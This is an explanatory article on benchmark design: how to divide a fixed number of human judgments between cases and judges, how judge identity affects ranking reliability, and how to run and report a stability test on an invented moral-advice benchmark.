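A benchmark's budget usually limits the total number of human judgments, which is the number of cases times the number of judges per case. With 4,800 judgments, the builders could have one person judge each of 4,800 cases, or 12 people judge each of 400. The better split depends mostly on the scoring rule. If models only have to match the majority verdict, extra cases usually help more than extra judges. If models have to match the spread of verdicts, each case probably needs more than ten judges. Testing whether the ranking of models is stable also requires several judges on at least some cases, because builders cannot measure how much judges disagree from one verdict per case.

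### Splitting a fixed budget

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) compared such splits by simulation. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) illustrates the choice with the example of reviewing a restaurant. A reviewer can ask 1,000 people to try one meal each (the forest), or ask 20 people to try the same 50 meals (the tree).

The simulation uses two imaginary models, one of which is better by design. For each case, a program draws the probability of each verdict from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. Simulated judges then vote with those probabilities. Model A answers with the same probabilities, so it imitates the public perfectly. Model B's answers are partly noise:

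B's probabilities = (1 − *ε*) × the public's probabilities + *ε* × random probabilities

In the main results, *ε* is 0.3. The program scores both models, repeats this 1,000 times, and checks whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce between two equally good models. A budget counts as sufficient if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

Pandita and colleagues tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgments, with 1 to 500 judges per case, on labels from five datasets. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for three of the datasets, including DICES (chatbot safety) and D3CODE (offensive comments).

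| Dataset | Matching the majority verdict | Matching the spread of verdicts (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 judgments, 1 judge per case | 1,000 judgments, 120 judges per case |
| DICES | 1,000 judgments, 1 judge per case | 500 judgments, 80 judges per case |
| D3CODE | 2,500 judgments, 2 judges per case | 1,000 judgments, 140 judges per case |

On every dataset, at least one scoring rule needed 1,000 judgments or fewer, almost always with more than ten judges per case.

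A small example shows why the two rules favour opposite splits. Suppose 70% of people accept an action, model A accepts it 70% of the time, and model B 60%. With one judge and one answer per case, A matches the judge 58% of the time and B 54%, so A scores higher if there are enough cases. With 100 judges and 100 answers per case, the majority is nearly always "acceptable" for the people and for both models, so both models get full marks. Under total variation, the extra judges help, because A's distance from the public shrinks towards 0 while B's settles near 0.10.

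Benchmark builders should not copy the smallest budgets directly. For DICES, 500 judgments with 80 judges per case cover only six cases. That is enough in the simulation because model B has the same kind of fault in every case. A real model may handle family quarrels well and medical dilemmas badly, and six cases could easily miss this. The simulated models also answered each case as many times as there were judges, so part of the benefit of more judges may come from more model answers, which cost very little. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results by collecting new data, which they say was beyond their budget.

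A more realistic target for divisive cases is 10 to 20 judges each. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that 20 judges per case are enough to estimate how closely disagreement follows group lines, and that adding more brings little improvement.

### Why an earlier study asked for far more

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used a similar simulation but found that far more judgments are needed. For many common measures, 5 to 10 responses per case were too few. Even with 1,000 cases, separating two models by their average error required at least 25 judges per case, or at least 25,000 judgments in total, compared with 1,000 or fewer in *Forest vs Tree*.

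The results conflict mostly because the differences between the models were not the same size. In *Forest vs Tree*, 30% of model B's behaviour was noise, which is a large fault. Homan and colleagues used numerical ratings and randomly moved model B's average rating on each case up or down by at most 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The smallest sufficient budget depended heavily on which of these limits they used.

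| Dataset | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Offensive tweets | 2,500 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Hate speech about Brexit | 10,000 | 100,000 | None found |

Each time the error limit was halved, the number of judgments needed grew by a factor of four to ten. A factor of at least four is expected because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments. Leading models often have close scores, so a benchmark meant to rank them should plan for the larger numbers of judgments.

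The total of 25,000 judgments is also partly due to using 1,000 cases. For toxic comments with a limit of 0.1, 2,000 judgments were enough when 100 people judged each of 20 cases. Both studies therefore support using more judges per case when the score depends on the average or the spread of opinion.

### When the same people judge many cases

Both simulations assume that every verdict comes from a different person. In practice, one person judges dozens of cases, and a strict judge tends to be strict on all of them. Twenty verdicts from one person therefore contain less information about the public than one verdict from each of twenty people.

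Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real verdicts while keeping track of who gave them. On the toxic comments, where the same people had judged batches of 20, the smallest budget for matching the majority rose from 500 to 2,500 judgments. They tested budgets in large steps, so the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold. On DICES, with 20% of the responses altered at random instead of 30%, 25,000 judgments were enough when they ignored the judges' identities, but even 50,000 were not enough when they tracked the judges.

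The total number of different judges therefore matters as well as the number per case. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) provides an extreme example. Eight models chose emojis to express the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences, and the same three people rated every choice. The usual statistical test found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the analysis instead treated the three judges as a sample from a larger population, no pair differed significantly. For two of the three judges, removing that judge alone changed the winning model.

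They explain this with a formula for reliability, which is 1 when differences in score reflect only differences between systems:

reliability = *S* / (*S* + *J*/judges + *C*/cases + *R*/(judges × cases))

*S* is the variance between the systems' true scores, *J* the variance due to judges favouring particular systems, *C* the variance due to cases suiting particular systems, and *R* the remaining variance. Adding cases reduces the last two terms but not *J*/judges. With three judges, no number of sentences would raise reliability to 0.8, a common minimum.

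Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 judges would be enough. This is probably too few, because they treat the whole observed spread between the models' scores as real. The judges' conflicting preferences would be expected to produce a larger spread than that even among eight equally good models. For example, one judge strongly preferred longer strings of emojis and another did not. People who judge moral advice may differ in the same way about long answers.

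Suppose a benchmark has 400 cases and 12 judges per case. If the same 12 people judge every case, the term for their preferences is *J*/12. If 240 people judge 20 cases each, the term falls to *J*/240 with the same number of judgments. However, recruiting more people costs more, and a careless judge is harder to spot from only 20 verdicts.

Evidence from speech technology also supports using a large group of judges. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, reports that rankings usually became stable with 100 to 200 judges. With 200 judges, comparing five or seven systems took about 1,000 sentences. These figures are slightly optimistic too, because the researchers compared each partial ranking with the full-data ranking, which included the same judgments.

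Changing the question may reduce the number of judges needed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the same kind of formula to language-model judges. When they scored responses from the MT-Bench benchmark one at a time from 0 to 5, five current models were needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 cases. In a smaller test on other material, where judges picked the better of two responses, one was enough. But a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so each pair has to appear in both orders. It would be worth testing whether people also agree more when they compare moral advice than when they score it.

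### Why search collections manage with fewer judgments

TREC normally assigns one judge to each topic, usually the person who wrote it. Carterette and Soboroff note that topics are the largest source of variation in this kind of experiment, so it makes sense to spend money on more topics.

Carterette and Allan (2005), in *Incremental Test Collections*, reduced the work further by choosing which documents to judge. A document that two systems rank equally provides no information about which system is better. One that only one of them ranks near the top provides a lot. At the start, each document's weight is

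weight = |1/(rank in system 1) − 1/(rank in system 2)|

A document ranked first by one system and tenth by the other has a weight of 0.9, while one ranked ninth and tenth has a weight of 0.01. The judge reads the documents with the highest weights first, and the program updates the weights as the judge finds relevant documents. The program ends judging on a topic when the trailing system would need an implausible number of further relevant documents to catch up. With more than two systems, each document gets the highest weight it has for any pair of systems.

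This method reached a tau of at least 0.9 with the official ranking using 95% fewer judgments on TREC-4 and TREC-6, and 94% fewer on TREC-5. On TREC-3, it reached only 0.87 with 95% fewer. For TREC-6, the judges would have read 3,649 documents instead of 72,270. Reading just each system's top five results gave almost the same tau with 6,652 documents, so much of the saving did not require clever selection.

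The method is safe for comparing a known set of systems if their scores are not too close and the judges' errors do not favour particular systems. With so few judgments, each one has more influence on the ranking, and Carterette and Soboroff found, using simulated judges, that systematic errors can then change the ranking substantially. Carterette and Allan also warn that the judgments may not work for systems that did not take part.

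Moral benchmarks with fixed verdicts can save judgments in a similar way. If two models give the same answer to a case, the judges' verdict cannot change which of the two is ahead. Suppose ten models give the same answer on 250 of 400 cases. The builders could skip those cases and have 32 people judge each of the other 150, which also takes 4,800 judgments. This would help rank the ten models, but it would not show how often any of them is right. A later model might also answer the skipped cases differently. Skipping cases therefore suits a company choosing between the ten models, but not a public benchmark.

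### A stability test on an invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark ranks 10 models on 400 cases with yes-or-no verdicts, and 12 people judge each case. The builders suspect that the judges' age affects the ranking, since it did in HUMAINE's comparison of chatbots. They divide the cases into 20 batches of 20 and give each batch to six people under 35 and six over 55. That makes 240 judges and 4,800 judgments. Before release, they run the following test.

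1. For each batch, pick one of the 12 judges at random and use that person's verdicts on all 20 cases. This makes an answer key with one judge per case. Rank the ten models with it.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times. For each of the 45 pairs of models, count how often each model is ahead. The smaller share is the swap probability that Voorhees used.
3. Do the same with only the younger judges, and then with only the older ones.
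4. Split the six younger judges of each batch at random into two threes. Make one key from the majority verdicts of each half, rank the models with both keys, and calculate tau. Repeat 1,000 times and take the average, then do the same for the older judges.
5. Pick three younger and three older judges for each batch, make one key from each three, and calculate tau between the two rankings. Repeat 1,000 times and take the average.

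Steps 4 and 5 have to use the same number of judges per key, because a key based on six people is steadier than one based on three. The program should also keep each person's verdicts together, because picking a new judge for every case would spread one person's leanings across many keys and make the ranking look more stable than it is.

Suppose the test gives these results.

| Rankings compared | Mean tau | Reversed pairs out of 45 |
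|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the younger judges | 0.87 | 3 |
| Two halves of the older judges | 0.82 | 4 |
| Younger judges and older judges | 0.60 | 9 |

Replacing some younger judges with other younger judges reverses about three pairs, while replacing them with older judges reverses about nine. Ordinary variation between judges therefore doesn't explain most of the difference between the age groups. To check this, the builders can shuffle the age labels among the 12 judges of each batch and repeat step 5. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a tau of 0.60 or lower, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

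If tau were only 0.60 between the halves of each group as well as between the two groups, the ranking would be unstable whoever judged, and the builders would need more judges or more cases before they could say anything about age. If all three values were near 0.87, they could publish a single ranking, at least for these two groups.

The counts from steps 2 and 3 show which models are affected.

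| Pair | First model ahead, all judges | Younger judges | Older judges | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 99% | 99% | 98% | A ranks above F |
| C and D | 55% | 56% | 53% | Too close to order |
| A and B | 53% | 97% | 4% | The order depends on age |

Younger judges clearly prefer A and older ones clearly prefer B, but when all the judges are combined, A and B look nearly tied, much like C and D. A test that drew answer keys only from the whole group would not have shown this split.

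Builders should choose how to group the judges before they see any rankings, because if they try twenty groupings, one will probably give a low tau by chance. Age, region or politics may also be the wrong way to group judges for a moral benchmark, so builders could instead group them by their answers about moral values, as in D3CODE.

So far the test has kept the 400 cases fixed. To see whether the ranking would hold on other cases of the same kind, the builders can also draw 400 cases at random in each round, allowing repeats. If the difference between two models on a single case has a standard deviation of 50 points, as in the earlier example, the average difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. A model would need a lead of about 5 points to stay ahead in roughly 98% of the rounds. If most leads are smaller, adding cases would help more than adding judges.

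### What to publish

The most useful thing to release is the full list of verdicts, each coded by judge, case, batch and the judge's group. Each judge's code needs to stay the same throughout so that others can repeat the test. Jha wanted to compare groups of judges in the HelpSteer2 dataset but could not, because it contained only combined scores and no record of who gave them. Moral opinions are sensitive, so builders should use broad age bands and leave out details that could identify someone.

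The release should also include the models' answers, the scoring rule and the date on which the builders chose the groups. Other researchers can then apply a different rule or divide the judges differently.

The ranking should show which pairs of models the data cannot order. Suppose the builders accept an order only if the same model is ahead in at least 95% of the keys from each age group. They might find that 29 of the 45 pairs meet this standard, 7 reverse clearly between the groups, and 9 are too close to call. They could then publish one ranking for each age group, mark the 9 close pairs as ties, and list the 7 that depend on age. They should also report the three taus next to the rankings, since the 0.60 between the age groups is hard to interpret without the 0.87 and 0.82 within them.

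Few papers publish even part of this. Anand examined papers that used language models as judges to compare systems, and fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.
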